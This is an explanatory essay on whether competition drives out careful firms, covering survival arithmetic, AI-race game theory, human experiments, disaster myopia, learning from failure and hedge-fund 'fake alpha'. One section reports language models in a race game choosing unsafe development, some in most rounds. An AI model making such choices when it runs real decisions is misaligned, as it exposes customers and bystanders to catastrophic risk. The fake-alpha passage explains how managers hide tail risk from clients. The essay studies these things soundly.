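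A careful firm is more likely to outlast a risky rival if it starts out larger. If it starts ten times as large as its only rival, the rival would take about 70 years to grow to nine times the careful firm's size, and the chance that the rival is ruined before then is about three in four.

K is the weak point of this model. After 34 years the careful firm has grown from $100 million to $525 million, and the arithmetic doesn't explain why a profitable company would have to close because its rival has $4.7 billion. K stands for whatever forces it out, such as prices it can't match or backers who want their money elsewhere. A family firm with loyal customers and no debt might have no such limit, and would then always outlast its rival. An investment fund whose clients compare results every year might lose them once a rival is one and a half times as large. The rival reaches that size in about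 six years, with only a 12% chance of ruin by then.

### How fast does market selection work?

Estimates from financial markets suggest that wealth can take a very long time to move away from people who make mistakes. *Natural Selection in Financial Markets* (Yan, 2008) models investors who misjudge the economy's average growth rate. If all investors have the same preferences, wealth eventually moves away from the mistaken ones, but with realistic numbers the process is "excessively slow". Even slight differences in preferences can let a mistaken investor eventually dominate the market, which is consistent with the market selection theorems.

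A rough calculation with the two traders from earlier gives a similar result. The optimist, who puts the catastrophe rate at 0.5% when it is 2%, falls behind the accurate trader by about 1.3% a year on average. At that rate, the optimist's wealth takes about 170 years to fall to a ninth of the accurate trader's, while the careful firm in the running example has 34 years.

Excessive caution can also last a long time. In *Loss Aversion, Survival and Asset Prices*, Easley and Yang studied investors who mind losses more than they value equal gains and so avoid shares. Investors without this aversion gradually take over the market, but after 100 years the loss-averse investors still have, on average, more than half of their original share of wealth. Being two percent more patient is enough for the loss-averse investors to take over instead. However, they lose their influence on share prices much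 sooner than their wealth, because they stop buying shares. A careful firm could similarly stay in business for decades while its rivals set the industry's prices and habits.

Selection can be faster when investors make many mistakes. In *High-Speed Natural Selection in Financial Markets with Large State Spaces*, Fedyk and Walden note that earlier estimates of how long selection takes ran to hundreds of years, but argue that it may be much quicker in markets with very many possible outcomes. In the calibration used by Fedyk, Heyerdahl-Larsen and Walden (2013) in *Market Selection and Welfare in a Multi-asset Economy*, an investor who misjudges the expected returns of many assets by 20% loses almost 95% of their wealth in about 25 years.

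The two sets of results are compatible. Someone who misjudges many assets makes many losing bets at once, and the losses add up every year. A firm that underestimates one rare catastrophe makes a single mistake, which costs it nothing until the catastrophe happens. Yan's slow case therefore seems the better guide to tail risk.

Even frequent losses don't always drive people out. *Learning fast or slow* found that day traders in Taiwan, as a group, lost money after fees in each of the 15 years it studied. Poor results made traders more likely to quit, but many carried on after long periods of losses.

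Among ordinary companies, efficiency is only weakly linked to growth. Dosi, Moschella and Tamagni, in *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth across US and Europe*, found that more productive manufacturers did not grow much faster than others in France, Germany, the United Kingdom or the United States. Improvements in a firm's relative productivity mattered more for growth than its level, and selection was somewhat stronger among small and medium-sized firms. *Corporate performances and market selection* (2010) found that greater efficiency among Italian and French industrial firms mostly led to lasting differences in profit and had little or no connection with growth.

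Selection through failure also looks weak. *Growth and survival of the `fitter'* (Dosi, Pugliese and Santoleri, 2017) followed new firms in the United States. More productive firms were more likely to survive, but relative profitability had no significant effect on survival. Productivity and profitability together explained only a modest part of which firms closed.

A firm that saves money on safeguards may pay the savings to its owners or waste them instead of using them to grow, which helps its careful rival. If only a quarter of the seven-point advantage went into faster growth, the risky firm would need 133 years to become nine times as large, and it would have a 93% chance of being ruined first. Against ten such firms with independent risks, the careful firm would still have a nearly even chance of outlasting them all.

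These studies measure everyday differences in efficiency, mostly among manufacturers, which need time to build new capacity. A software company can serve many more customers without building a factory, so a cost advantage may win it market share much faster. The weak average link between productivity and growth is also a poor guide to firms that depend on outside money, because their backers can leave much sooner than their customers.

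### When backers lose patience

In *The Limits of Arbitrage*, the economists Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny (1997) explain how investors can punish a correct decision. They start with two nearly identical contracts to deliver German government bonds, one priced at 240,000 Deutschmarks in London and the other at 245,000 in Frankfurt. A trader buys the cheaper one, sells the other and puts down deposits of 6,500 marks. If the two prices meet, the trader makes 5,000 marks. But if the Frankfurt price first rises to 250,000, the exchange there demands another 5,000 marks at once. A trader who can't find the money has to close the position at a loss, even though the gap between the prices has doubled and the trade is better than before.

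Professional traders mostly use other people's money, which makes the problem worse. The clients don't understand the strategy in detail, so they judge it by its results. In Shleifer and Vishny's model, a manager starts with funds F₁ and puts D₁ of them into an underpriced asset. If the asset's price moves from p₁ to p₂, the manager's funds become

F₂ = F₁ − aD₁(1 − p₂/p₁),

where a measures how strongly clients react. With a = 1, they leave their money where it is and the fund shrinks only by its losses. With a = 3, a manager who has invested all of a $100 million fund and sees the price fall 10% is left with $70 million, because the clients take out $20 million on top of the $10 million loss. They leave just when the asset is cheapest and its expected return is highest.

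Clients can't tell whether a loss came from chance, from a mispricing that has become worse before it corrects, or from a manager's poor judgement. If managers differ a lot in ability, it makes sense for clients to leave after a bad result. Managers who expect this also make smaller bets against mispricing from the start.

A careful firm's backers have a similar problem. They see its results trail a rival's year after year, and can't easily tell whether it is guarding against a real danger or is badly managed. Years without a catastrophe should not, on their own, change their minds much about the danger. If a backer at first thinks the risky practice is equally likely to have an annual catastrophe rate of 2% or zero, ten years without a catastrophe should lower their probability for the 2% rate only from 50% to 45%. But a backer who never knew what danger the firm was guarding against can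 judge it only by its poor results.

The best-known case is the end of the dot-com boom. Value investors, who buy shares that look cheap relative to a company's profits or assets, largely avoided technology shares in the late 1990s, and many lost clients as those shares soared. Clients of Julian Robertson's hedge fund firm, Tiger Management, began withdrawing money in 1998, and he announced its closure in March 2000, the month the technology-heavy Nasdaq index peaked. Tiger had also lost heavily on other trades, including a bet against the yen, so its caution about technology shares was not the only reason clients had to leave. Still, clients can move their money to rivals shortly before a bubble bursts, even when their investment manager is right about the bubble.

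So estimates that market selection is slow probably overstate how safe careful firms are. Compounding alone may take a century or more to shift wealth between firms, but clients can withdraw their money within months. A firm that funds itself can wait for a rare catastrophe much longer than one that has to win over its backers every year.

### The AI race game

A careful firm may also stay in business but stop being careful. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models this as a race between firms to dominate a field of AI. At each step, a firm either follows or skips safety precautions, which cost money and slow it down. A safe firm moves at speed 1 and needs W steps to finish, while an unsafe firm moves at speed s and finishes in W/s. Each step brings in some revenue, and the winner gets a large prize B, which firms share if they tie. A firm that always skips precautions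 loses everything it has earned with probability p. If it skips them half the time, the risk is half as large.

Teams learn by copying. Each one occasionally compares its average payoff with another's and adopts the other's strategy with probability

1/(1 + e^(−β × payoff difference)),

so better results attract more imitators, and β sets how strongly. Now and then a team tries a strategy at random. Han and colleagues calculated which strategies a population of 100 teams would use most over the long run.

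In a short race, the prize matters far more than the revenue along the way. The table shows what a team earns against one rival when s = 1.5 and p = 0.6, in units of one whole prize over the time a safe team needs to finish.

| Team's choice | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.50 | 0 |
| Unsafe | 0.60 | 0.30 |

Two safe teams share the prize. An unsafe team beats a safe one and finishes in two-thirds of the time, but has a 40% chance of keeping its winnings, so its expected payoff is 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.60. Two unsafe teams get half of that each, or 0.30. A team therefore earns more by being unsafe whatever its rival does, but both earn more if both are safe than if both are unsafe.

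The general conditions follow from the same four payoffs. Two safe teams do better than two unsafe ones if 1/2 is larger than (1 − p)s/2, which means

p > 1 − 1/s.

Copying favours the strategy that does better on average against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals. For safety to win on this test, 1/2 + 0 must be larger than (1 − p)(s + s/2), which means

p > 1 − 1/(3s).

When unsafe teams develop 1.5 times as fast as safe ones (s = 1.5), unsafe development is better for the teams as a group if the risk of disaster is below 0.33, and the teams choose it. Above 0.33, safety is better for the group, but teams that copy more successful rivals come to adopt it only once the risk exceeds 0.78. Han and colleagues call the range between the two values the dilemma zone and argue that regulation is useful there.

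Within that zone, when p is above 1 − 1/(2s), here 0.67, a team facing a safe rival earns more by staying safe too. It skips precautions only because it fears the rival will skip them. A credible promise from the rival would therefore be enough to make it take precautions when p is between 0.67 and 0.78. Below 0.67, each team would want to break such a promise.

A strategy of starting safe and then copying the rival's last move helps little in a short race, because the unsafe rival takes the lead in the first round and keeps it. More competitors also make safety less likely, since one unsafe team is enough to beat all the safe ones. As the number of teams grows, the dilemma zone expands until there is no level of risk at which teams choose safety on their own.

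The outcome also depends on who competes with whom. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) ran the game on networks. The results barely changed when every team had four neighbours on a grid. But when a few teams had very many connections and most had few, unsafe development became much less common under almost all conditions. This suggests that influencing a few well-connected firms could change how the others behave.

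### Why long races differ

In a race of a million steps, the prize is worth very little per step, so teams earn mostly from their regular revenue. If an unsafe team is found out, customers reject its product for that round. With the revenue and costs that Han and colleagues use, and a 50% chance of detection in each round, two safe teams earn 1 each per round. Before allowing for disaster, an unsafe team earns 1.2 against a safe team and 1.5 against another unsafe team. A safe team facing an unsafe one earns 1.8, because it gets all the customers whenever its rival is caught.

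If the risk of disaster is 20%, those unsafe payoffs fall to 0.96 and 1.2. Each team is now better off being safe whatever its rival does, but both would earn more if both were unsafe. This is the reverse of the earlier conflict, and Han and colleagues conclude that policy should encourage risk-taking in such cases. At higher risk, safety is again best for both teams, and they choose it.

Their advice depends on how the model counts harm and risk. The model defines collective benefit as the average payoff of the teams in the race, which leaves out harm to customers and bystanders. Including that harm would lower the level of risk at which safety becomes the better choice. The model also gives a race of a million steps the same total risk of disaster as a race of a hundred. If the risk per year were constant, as in the running example, the total would rise from 18% over ten years to 50% over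 34. Long races would then favour caution more strongly than the model suggests, but short ones would still be dangerous for careful firms.

*Evolutionary game theory* (Han, 2023) describes later work on escaping the dilemma. Punishing every team that takes risks held back useful innovation when the risk was low. Voluntary but binding safety agreements, with penalties only for teams that sign and then break them, worked better in the simulations. Nobody knows the risk early in a technology's life, and these agreements don't require a regulator to know it.

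### People playing the game

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) reports how people behaved in such a race. Participants played online in pairs, as companies developing a technology. In every round they chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and also paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize of 100 units, or half of it in a tie, but could then lose everything. The chance of losing everything rose with the share of unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

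The researchers had registered two main predictions in advance, and both failed. Participants facing a maximum risk of 90% did not choose unsafe development significantly less often than those facing 60%. Participants' scores on a separate test of risk appetite did not predict their choices either. The researchers added the 10% group later to check whether a bigger difference would appear at low risk. That group chose unsafe development more often, but the difference was not significant once the analysis accounted for how each race had developed.

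The rules of the game may explain part of the first failure. In a nine-round race, two players who always choose safety tie and earn 59 units each. A player who makes a single unsafe choice wins by half a step. Even with a maximum risk of 90%, one unsafe choice in nine carries only a 10% chance of losing everything, so that player can expect about 99 units, or about 103 if the maximum risk is 60%. A single unsafe choice was therefore very profitable under both conditions, at least until the rival responded.

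Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in the choices of 338 participants from the second round onwards. The clearest pattern was that people responded to their rivals. When a participant was level with the rival and had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were nearly twice as high if the rival had just made one. People whose first choice was unsafe also tended to make more unsafe choices later.

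The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen safety, each step of lead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter, and being behind raised them correspondingly. But this result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. It also disappeared among participants who had just made an unsafe choice.

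The researchers examined these patterns after their planned tests had failed, so a new experiment is needed to confirm them. Every participant also had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much less risk people would have taken without competition. The response to rivals' choices is the most believable result, since it is strong and similar behaviour is common in other repeated games. This response could also end caution faster than bankruptcy or impatient clients would, because competitors who see one firm drop its safeguards can follow without any careful firm having to fail.

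### Language models playing the game

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues had AI language models play the same game. Over the first five rounds, people had chosen unsafe development 56% of the time. The models ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 chose it 22% and 33% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano, at 54%, was close to the human rate.

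Players with similar averages could have different reasons for their choices. The rival's last move was the best predictor of what both people and Claude Sonnet 5 did. GPT-5-nano's choices depended more on the gap between the players, and two of the Gemini models responded most to the stated level of risk. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano made unsafe choices more often when it was behind (33%) than when it was ahead (20%). When its instructions described an executive at the risk-tolerant end of a gambling scale, the pattern reversed, with 50% unsafe choices when behind and 63% when ahead.

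It is unclear how well the models understood the race. Pham and colleagues tested this in detail on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was not among the seven they compared with people. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out the current state of the race only 37% and expected payoffs only 17% of the time. Stronger models might do much better. All the findings are exploratory, and a low rate of unsafe choices in a game doesn't show that a model would run a company cautiously.

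The lack of variety within each model is more relevant to market selection. The researchers sorted all the races by the players' moves and positions and found eleven common patterns of play. People showed all eleven, but every race by Claude Opus 5 fell into just two, and 95% of GPT-5-nano's fell into three. Companies that left such decisions to the same model would probably act more alike than companies run by different people, so they would tend to keep or drop their safeguards together.

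## Why do ruinous practices return after the firms that used them have failed?

A practice can outlast any firm that uses it. Each risky firm in the running example will eventually be ruined, but other firms can adopt the same practice before or after that happens. Competition removes the practice only if firms stop using it faster than others take it up.

### New firms replace the failed ones

Suppose one new risky firm opens every year, and each risky firm has a 2% chance of ruin every year. While there are only a few of them, less than one fails in a typical year, so their number grows. It levels off when failures match openings, at

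1 / 0.02 = 50 firms.

The number of firms using the practice eventually levels off at about 50, although every one of them eventually fails. The number rises slowly, reaching about 25 after 35 years and 43 after a century. If the practice were twice as dangerous, the number would level off at 25. The same arithmetic limited the number of profit maximisers in Dutta and Radner's model.

If a single catastrophe ruins all the firms at once, the long-run average is still 50, but the number of firms using the practice drops to zero after each catastrophe and then rises by one a year until the next. It exceeds a hundred about 13% of the time. Someone who looked at the industry just after a catastrophe would conclude that competition had eliminated the practice.

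### Copying faster than ruin

Existing firms can also switch to the practice. A simple model of this resembles the ones epidemiologists use for infections that people can catch more than once. Let x be the share of firms that use the practice, and let c be the number of careful firms that each risky firm wins over per year while the practice is rare. As it spreads, there are fewer careful firms left to convert. Suppose too that a careful newcomer replaces every ruined firm, which is the most favourable assumption for caution. Then

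change in x per year = c·x(1 − x) − 0.02x.

The practice dies out if c is below the catastrophe rate of 2%. Otherwise its share settles at 1 − 0.02/c.

| Each risky firm wins a convert every | Long-run share of firms using the practice | Time to grow from 1% of firms to half that share |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 0 | never |
| 25 years | 50% | 195 years |
| 10 years | 80% | 55 years |
| 2 years | 96% | 9 years |

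The practice can spread even if firms rarely copy it, because a risky firm lasts 50 years on average and needs to inspire only slightly more than one imitator in that time. If the practice ruined a fifth of its users every year, each firm would need to inspire more than one imitator every five years.

A catastrophe that hits every user at once eliminates the practice, but one newcomer can bring it back. If each firm using the practice leads another to adopt it every two years, its share can grow from 1% of firms to half in about nine years. There is an 83% chance that no new catastrophe happens in that time.

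### What the survivors seem to teach

Managers who study successful companies before copying them may still choose badly, because their sample leaves out the companies that failed. *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (Denrell, 2003) shows that a risky practice with no effect on performance across all firms can seem to improve it among the survivors.

Survivorship bias can make a bad practice look good. Suppose 1,000 firms use a practice that brings 12% growth in ordinary years but carries a 10% chance of total ruin every year, so its average return is only 0.8% a year. Another 1,000 firms of the same initial size are careful and grow 5% a year. After ten years, about 349 of the risky firms are left, each 3.1 times its original size, while the careful firms are 1.6 times theirs. A survey of companies still in business would show that firms using the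 practice grew much faster and that the 349 largest companies all use it. But with the 651 failures included, the risky firms' combined capital has grown by only 8% in ten years, compared with 63% for the careful firms. The survivors would show the same 12% annual growth whatever the chance of ruin, because they are the firms that avoided it.

According to Krakovsky (2004), writing for Stanford's business school, the idea came to Jerker Denrell at a seminar on people who had founded several companies. The speaker described these founders as persistent and good at winning support from sceptics. Denrell thought a spectacular failure would require the same qualities. He also found that people describe the same behaviour differently once they know how it turned out, calling a decision visionary if it worked and reckless if it didn't. Some experts on "best practices" told him they hadn't looked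 at failures because they were interested in success.

Statistical methods can correct for missing failures only if some firms have already failed, and before a common catastrophe none have.

Firms are most likely to look for something to copy when they think they are doing badly. Strang and Macy's *In search of excellence* (2001) builds a model of business fads on this idea, which it calls adaptive emulation. Strang and Still's *In search of the Èlite* (2004) compares adaptive emulation with reports from managers whose job was to study other companies' methods. The managers did start from problems and rely heavily on success stories, but they also paid close attention to prestigious firms. A careful firm whose results trail its rivals' every year has this kind of problem, and the success stories it finds may come from firms that have only been lucky so far.

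A firm can also misread its own success. *Organizational Learning from Extreme Performance Experience* (Kim, Kim and Miner, 2009) quotes a senior manager at a small Californian bank that lent mainly to new immigrants. Results in the first couple of years beat everyone's expectations, so the bank kept concentrating on those customers. The manager later called this "a pretty risky strategy", and the bank gave it up. Researchers use the term *superstitious learning* for crediting success to the wrong cause, and Pernell-Gallagher (2016), in *Superstitious learning and the credit crisis*, applies it to banks that dealt in collateralized debt obligations, bundles of loans or bonds sold to investors in slices. Almost a decade after the financial crisis, Pernell-Gallagher found that the banks' pay practices and risky strategies had hardly changed.

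### Choosing winners too early

Investors and customers also choose between firms by their results so far. Levinthal and Posen (2007), in *Myopia of Selection*, simulated how often such selection eliminates the wrong firms. Each of 200 firms made 20 yes-or-no decisions whose payoffs depended on one another, and tried to improve by changing one decision at a time. In every period, a firm's chance of survival depended on how its current performance compared with the best firm's. The firms searched for improvements in four ways, which all led to the same average long-run performance if no firms were eliminated.

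When selection was strong enough to remove about 95% of the firms over 100 periods, between 65% and 77% of the survivors were the wrong firms, because eliminated firms would have overtaken them by the end if they had stayed in business. Selection still did better than choosing ten survivors at random, which would have been wrong about 95% of the time.

The error rate was highest among firms that perfected one half of the business before starting on the other. They improved quickly at first, but much of what they had learned became useless once they began changing the second half. The correlation between their performance in period 15 and their final performance was only 0.27, compared with 0.52 for firms that considered the whole business together and tested changes before making them. Selecting firms on their last twenty periods of results, instead of only the latest, increased errors for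 three of the four kinds of firm.

None of these firms carried tail risk. The mistakes came from the ordinary ups and downs of learning, in a stable environment where current results contained some information about the future. Selection between careful and risky firms is probably even less reliable, because current results contain almost no information about a catastrophe that has yet to happen.

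### How quiet years wear down caution

People tend to give rare events too much weight when they read the odds and too little when they learn from experience. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) contrasts someone who reads the risks on a drug's package insert with someone who decides whether to back up a computer from their own past experience. For example, people who choose repeatedly between losing 1 for certain and a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20 at first prefer the certain loss, which works like an insurance premium. After fewer than five rounds of seeing the results, they come to prefer the gamble.

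Ruinous practices return partly because small samples often miss rare events. Ten rounds of that gamble have a 60% chance of containing no loss, and a manager with ten years' experience of a practice with a 2% annual catastrophe rate has an 82% chance of never having seen a catastrophe. Barron and Ursino (2013) argue in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* that people also give too little weight to rare events for reasons beyond this sampling error. A firm can correct a small sample with records that go back further than one career, but those records may not change how people weigh the events in them.

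Guttentag and Herring (1986), in *Disaster Myopia in International Banking*, used psychology to explain why banks take on more risk as a crisis recedes into the past. They attributed it to *disaster myopia*, a systematic tendency to underestimate the probability of rare, very large shocks, which they traced to two mental shortcuts. People judge how likely an event is by how easily they can recall an example, and examples become harder to recall as time passes. Once a probability seems low enough, busy managers treat it as zero.

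Even a lender who reasons correctly becomes less worried over time. If the lender starts out, like the careful firm's backer, thinking annual catastrophe rates of 2% and zero are equally likely, their average estimate should fall from 1% to 0.66% after 35 years without a catastrophe and to 0.23% after a century. If the lender ignores anything below 0.5%, they stop planning for the danger after about 54 years, and fading memory makes this happen sooner.

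Guttentag and Herring's main example is lending to foreign countries, which expanded rapidly in the 1970s. In December 1982, four months after a debt crisis broke out, nine major American banks had claims on Brazil equal to 49% of their capital and claims on Mexico equal to 45%. Eight of the ten largest American banks had lent more than their equity to five countries that were struggling to repay, and three had lent more than twice their equity. American law limited how much a national bank could lend to one borrower, but it generally treated borrowers in the same country as separate, even though a shortage of foreign currency could stop all of them from repaying at once.

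A bank that charged enough to build a reserve against a rare catastrophic shock would probably have lost business to banks that ignored the risk. Guttentag and Herring thought that competition might therefore drive out prudent banks, while the others could survive for decades.

If the true probability of a shock is unknown, nobody can prove that a bank underestimated it, even after the shock happens. Banks might also take the same risks knowingly, because they expect a government rescue or because their managers gain from the practice before a shock happens. But an outsider can check whether a bank has worked out how much it would lose in a shock. A bank that has never done so has probably given the shock little thought.

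### How much would firms have to learn?

Firms can also give up a practice after seeing others fail. In the copying model, suppose each failure frightens m other users into becoming careful. The practice then dies out if 0.02 × (1 + m) is at least c. This requires m to be at least 4 if each risky firm wins a convert every ten years, and at least 24 if it wins one every two years.

The best-known evidence that organisations learn from failure comes from orbital launches. In *Failing to Learn?*, Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai (2010) studied more than 4,600 launches in nine countries between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed. They estimated how an organisation's past successes and failures affected its next launch, and found that organisations with past failures were less likely to have later launches fail. According to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, organisations also kept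 89% of what they learned from a failure after one year, compared with 34% of what they learned from a success.

Keeping 89% of knowledge each year is impressive when one launch in eleven fails, but it isn't enough when catastrophes are rare. If knowledge kept fading at that rate, half would be gone in six years and only 0.3% would remain after fifty.

NASA's history fits this pattern of forgetting. After the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, the agency hired more safety staff, gave them higher status and strengthened its procedures. UT News' *On Challenger anniversary we need to remember lessons* (2016) describes how these lessons faded as deadlines became more important, until managers again accepted potential problems as normal. In 2002, a piece of insulation broke off the shuttle Atlantis during launch and damaged a booster. The mission succeeded, and NASA barely investigated.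 Insulation broke off again during Columbia's launch in January 2003 and led to the deaths of all seven crew members.

The statistical evidence for learning from failure may be weaker than it looks. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* tested the usual method, which relates each outcome to the running totals of past successes and failures, on random data in which nobody learned anything. The method still usually found statistically significant signs of learning. Because each failure comes at the end of a run of successes, successes appear to raise the risk of failure and failures appear to lower it.

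The paper then applied the method to American liver transplants. When the researchers assigned deaths at random, the apparent learning effect was about twice as large as with the real deaths. With a sounder method, they found no direct evidence that transplant centres learned from deaths that occurred within a day of surgery. If anything, the next patient was more likely to die. But this test covered only the ten operations after a death, so it could have missed slower learning. The paper lists Madsen and Desai's study among those that used a method similar to the first. This makes the 89% figure much less certain, though their finding could still be right because additional controls can reduce the problem.

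### Learning from other firms' failures

A ruined firm can't use what it learned, so whether a ruinous practice returns depends mostly on whether other firms learn from the failure. Kim and Miner (2007), in *Vicarious learning from the failures and near-failures of others*, examined whether American commercial banks became more likely to survive after other banks and thrifts (savings institutions) got into trouble. They found that banks benefited more from failures and near-failures in their own area than from those elsewhere. Near-failures of other banks helped more than outright failures, while for thrifts the two had about the same effect. One possible reason for the difference among banks is that a bank that recovers still exists, so others can see what saved it.

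People may learn from a near miss only if they recognise it as a kind of failure. This could explain why people learn from banks' near-collapses, while NASA neglected the Atlantis incident. A bank that nearly collapses has visibly done badly before it recovers, whereas Atlantis completed its mission and counted as a success.

Experience doesn't always help. In their later study of American banks founded between 1984 and 1998, Kim and colleagues found that recovering from very poor performance improved a bank's chances of survival only after it had done so enough times. The first few recoveries made failure more likely, perhaps because the bank drew the wrong lessons from so little evidence. A firm exposed to a ruinous loss is unlikely to get that much experience.

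Large banks seem to have learned little from the financial crisis of 1998. Fahlenbrach, Prilmeier and Stulz (2011) found in *This Time Is the Same* that banks that did badly in 1998 tended to do badly again in the crisis a decade later. This suggests that their losses came from lasting features of how they did business, and that they had not adapted after 1998.

### When failure teaches an industry

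Other firms can learn from a failure only if they can see it. Rocket launches are public, and their failures are hard to conceal (University of Colorado Denver, *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success*, 2010). Inside companies, blame gives people a reason to hide mistakes. The management scholar Amy Edmondson asked executives what share of failures in their organisations truly deserved blame (quoted in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*). They usually answered 2% to 5%, but said that people treated 70% to 90% as blameworthy, and many failures therefore went unreported.

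People also have to agree on why a firm failed. Engineers can often trace a lost rocket to a particular part. When a lender collapses, its competitors can blame a recession or a foolish chief executive and keep using the same practice. This is more likely because people tend to see a failed firm's managers as worse than those of a similar firm that was lucky, as in Denrell's observation about visionary and reckless decisions.

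Finally, someone has to record what happened, preferably someone outside the failed firm, because its staff and files may soon scatter. After the space shuttle Columbia disaster, investigators went through 30,000 documents, conducted more than 200 interviews and recommended 29 changes. Desai thinks the airline industry has learned from its accidents, and it too has outside investigators who publish their findings.

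Even a visible, well-understood and well-documented failure, such as NASA's loss of Challenger, may not change behaviour for long. The insurer 20th Century knew exactly what the Northridge earthquake had cost it, but went back to selling earthquake cover when it began to lose car insurance customers.

An industry has more chances to learn when its firms fail independently. If 500 firms use a practice with a 2% chance of catastrophe each year and fail separately, about ten fail every year, which can remind managers at the other firms of the danger before they forget the last failure. If the firms all fail together, this happens once every fifty years on average, and most of the managers in charge will never have seen the previous catastrophe. Industries are therefore most likely to learn to avoid practices whose failures are independent, which are the practices that selection by growth is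 least able to remove.

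## Why are managers paid for taking hidden risks?

Ruinous practices can also return even when everyone remembers the danger, because the people who run a firm may profit from them even if the firm doesn't. A manager who is paid a bonus on this year's profit usually keeps it if a catastrophe comes later. Economists have studied this problem most closely in hedge funds, lightly regulated investment funds whose managers take a share of the gains and often don't tell clients how they made them.

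### How to make fake alpha

Investors pay fund managers for *alpha*, the return above fair compensation for the risks taken. *Fake alpha* is return that appears to come from skill but is payment for carrying hidden tail risk. *The Hedge Fund Game* (Foster and Young, 2007) explains how a manager can produce fake alpha, using the example of an imaginary manager called Oz, who opens a fund with $100 million.

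Oz runs a fund that starts with $100 million. He sells contracts that each pay the buyer $1 million if a certain event happens within the year, such as an unusually large rise in the stock market. The event has a 10% chance, so the fair price of a contract is $100,000. Oz keeps enough money in the fund to pay every buyer in full. He can count the money from sales toward this, so he can sell c contracts, where c = 100 + 0.1c, or about 111. If the event doesn't happen, the fund keeps $111.1 million, a gain of 11.1%. If it does, the buyers receive the whole fund. Leaving out interest, the fund's expected value is 0.9 × $111.1 million, or $100 million, which is what it started with.

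Oz still has a 59% chance of a five-year record with no losses. Hedge funds commonly charge 2% of assets a year plus 20% of gains, which in a good year gives Oz about 4.2% of the fund. If he collects fees only in good years, he can expect nearly $18 million over five years, and the expected value of his clients' $100 million falls to about $82 million. Foster and Young's version includes interest and pays Oz the 2% even in the year of the crash, so his expected earnings rise to more than $19 million. After a crash, he can open another fund under a new name.

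### Capital Decimation Partners

A more ordinary version of this scheme can produce a record that most managers would envy. In *Risk Management for Hedge Funds*, Lo (2001) invented a fund called Capital Decimation Partners and calculated how it would have performed at actual market prices from January 1992 to December 1999. The fund only sold put options on the S&P 500 index of American shares, in effect insuring buyers against a sharp fall in the market. The options lasted at most three months and paid the buyer if the index fell more than about 7% below its level at the time of sale.

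The fund would have multiplied its clients' money 27-fold in eight years, while the index grew 3.7-fold. It lost money in only 6 of the 96 months, compared with 36 for the index. Its return per unit of volatility, the usual measure of whether a fund's returns justify its risk, was about twice the index's. It lost nearly a third of its value in August and September 1998, but recovered by November and ended the year up 87%.

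The economist James Hamilton points out on his blog, Econbrowser, that a large enough fall in the market would eventually wipe out the fund's capital, so its guaranteed long-run return is minus 100%. Eight years of results contain very little information about when that will happen. Lo calculates that estimating the probability of a 5%-a-year event with a standard error of one percentage point would take 475 years of data. By the same formula, estimating the risky firm's 2% catastrophe rate with a standard error of half a percentage point would take 784 years.

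Lo designed a second fund to show that clients can inspect a fund's investments and still fail to protect themselves. The fund buys more of a company's shares when their price falls and sells some when it rises, changing how much it borrows as it goes. These trades reproduce the gains and losses of selling a put option on the shares, but a client who sees every trade may think the manager is looking for bargains. If the fund made such trades in 500 companies, a client would have to work out from the list how much the whole fund would lose in a crash.

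Spreading money across many such funds may not help either. Lo gives a formula for the correlation between funds whose results are unrelated in ordinary times but all suffer the same shock in a catastrophe. If the catastrophe has a 0.1% probability and its effect has ten times the variance of each fund's ordinary results, the correlation between two funds is below 1% overall but about 91% during the catastrophe. The client would see almost no sign in their records that the funds could fail together.

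### Mimicking a skilled manager

Foster and Young proved that a manager with no skill can imitate any series of excess returns (returns above a benchmark such as government bonds), without knowing how a skilled manager would earn them. To fake an excess return of α in one year, the manager sells fairly priced cover against an event with probability α/(1 + α). The fund then delivers α with probability 1/(1 + α) and loses everything otherwise. Repeating this for T years succeeds with probability

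(1 + α)^(−T).

| Excess return faked each year | No crash in 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 91% | 82% |
| 3% | 86% | 74% | 55% |
| 5% | 78% | 61% | 38% |
| 10% | 62% | 39% | 15% |
| 20% | 40% | 16% | 3% |

Requiring daily reports instead of yearly ones doesn't change these odds, because the manager can fake a tiny gain every day with the same overall chance of success.

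The formula also gives a lower bound on the imitator's expected pay. Suppose a skilled manager reliably earns an extra 3% a year for ten years. An imitator has a 74% chance of producing the same record, so under any contract without penalties, the imitator's expected fees are at least 74% of the skilled manager's. Before fees, the skilled manager's fund ends up 34% larger than the benchmark, while the imitator adds nothing on average. As a share of the fund's expected size, the imitator's expected fees are therefore at least as high as the skilled manager's.

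Faking a small excess return is safer for a manager than faking a large one. An extra 3% a year would attract plenty of clients, and more than half of the managers who faked it would still have a perfect record after twenty years.

### Why deferral and clawback aren't enough

One obvious remedy is to defer managers' pay. Foster and Young consider a manager who receives nothing for ten years and then 20% of the fund's gains above the benchmark. If the benchmark doubles over the decade, a manager who starts with $100 million and fakes returns of 3% a year above the benchmark has a 74% chance of receiving $13.8 million. Managers whose funds crash within the ten years get no fee, but faking returns still pays well on average and costs almost nothing to set up.

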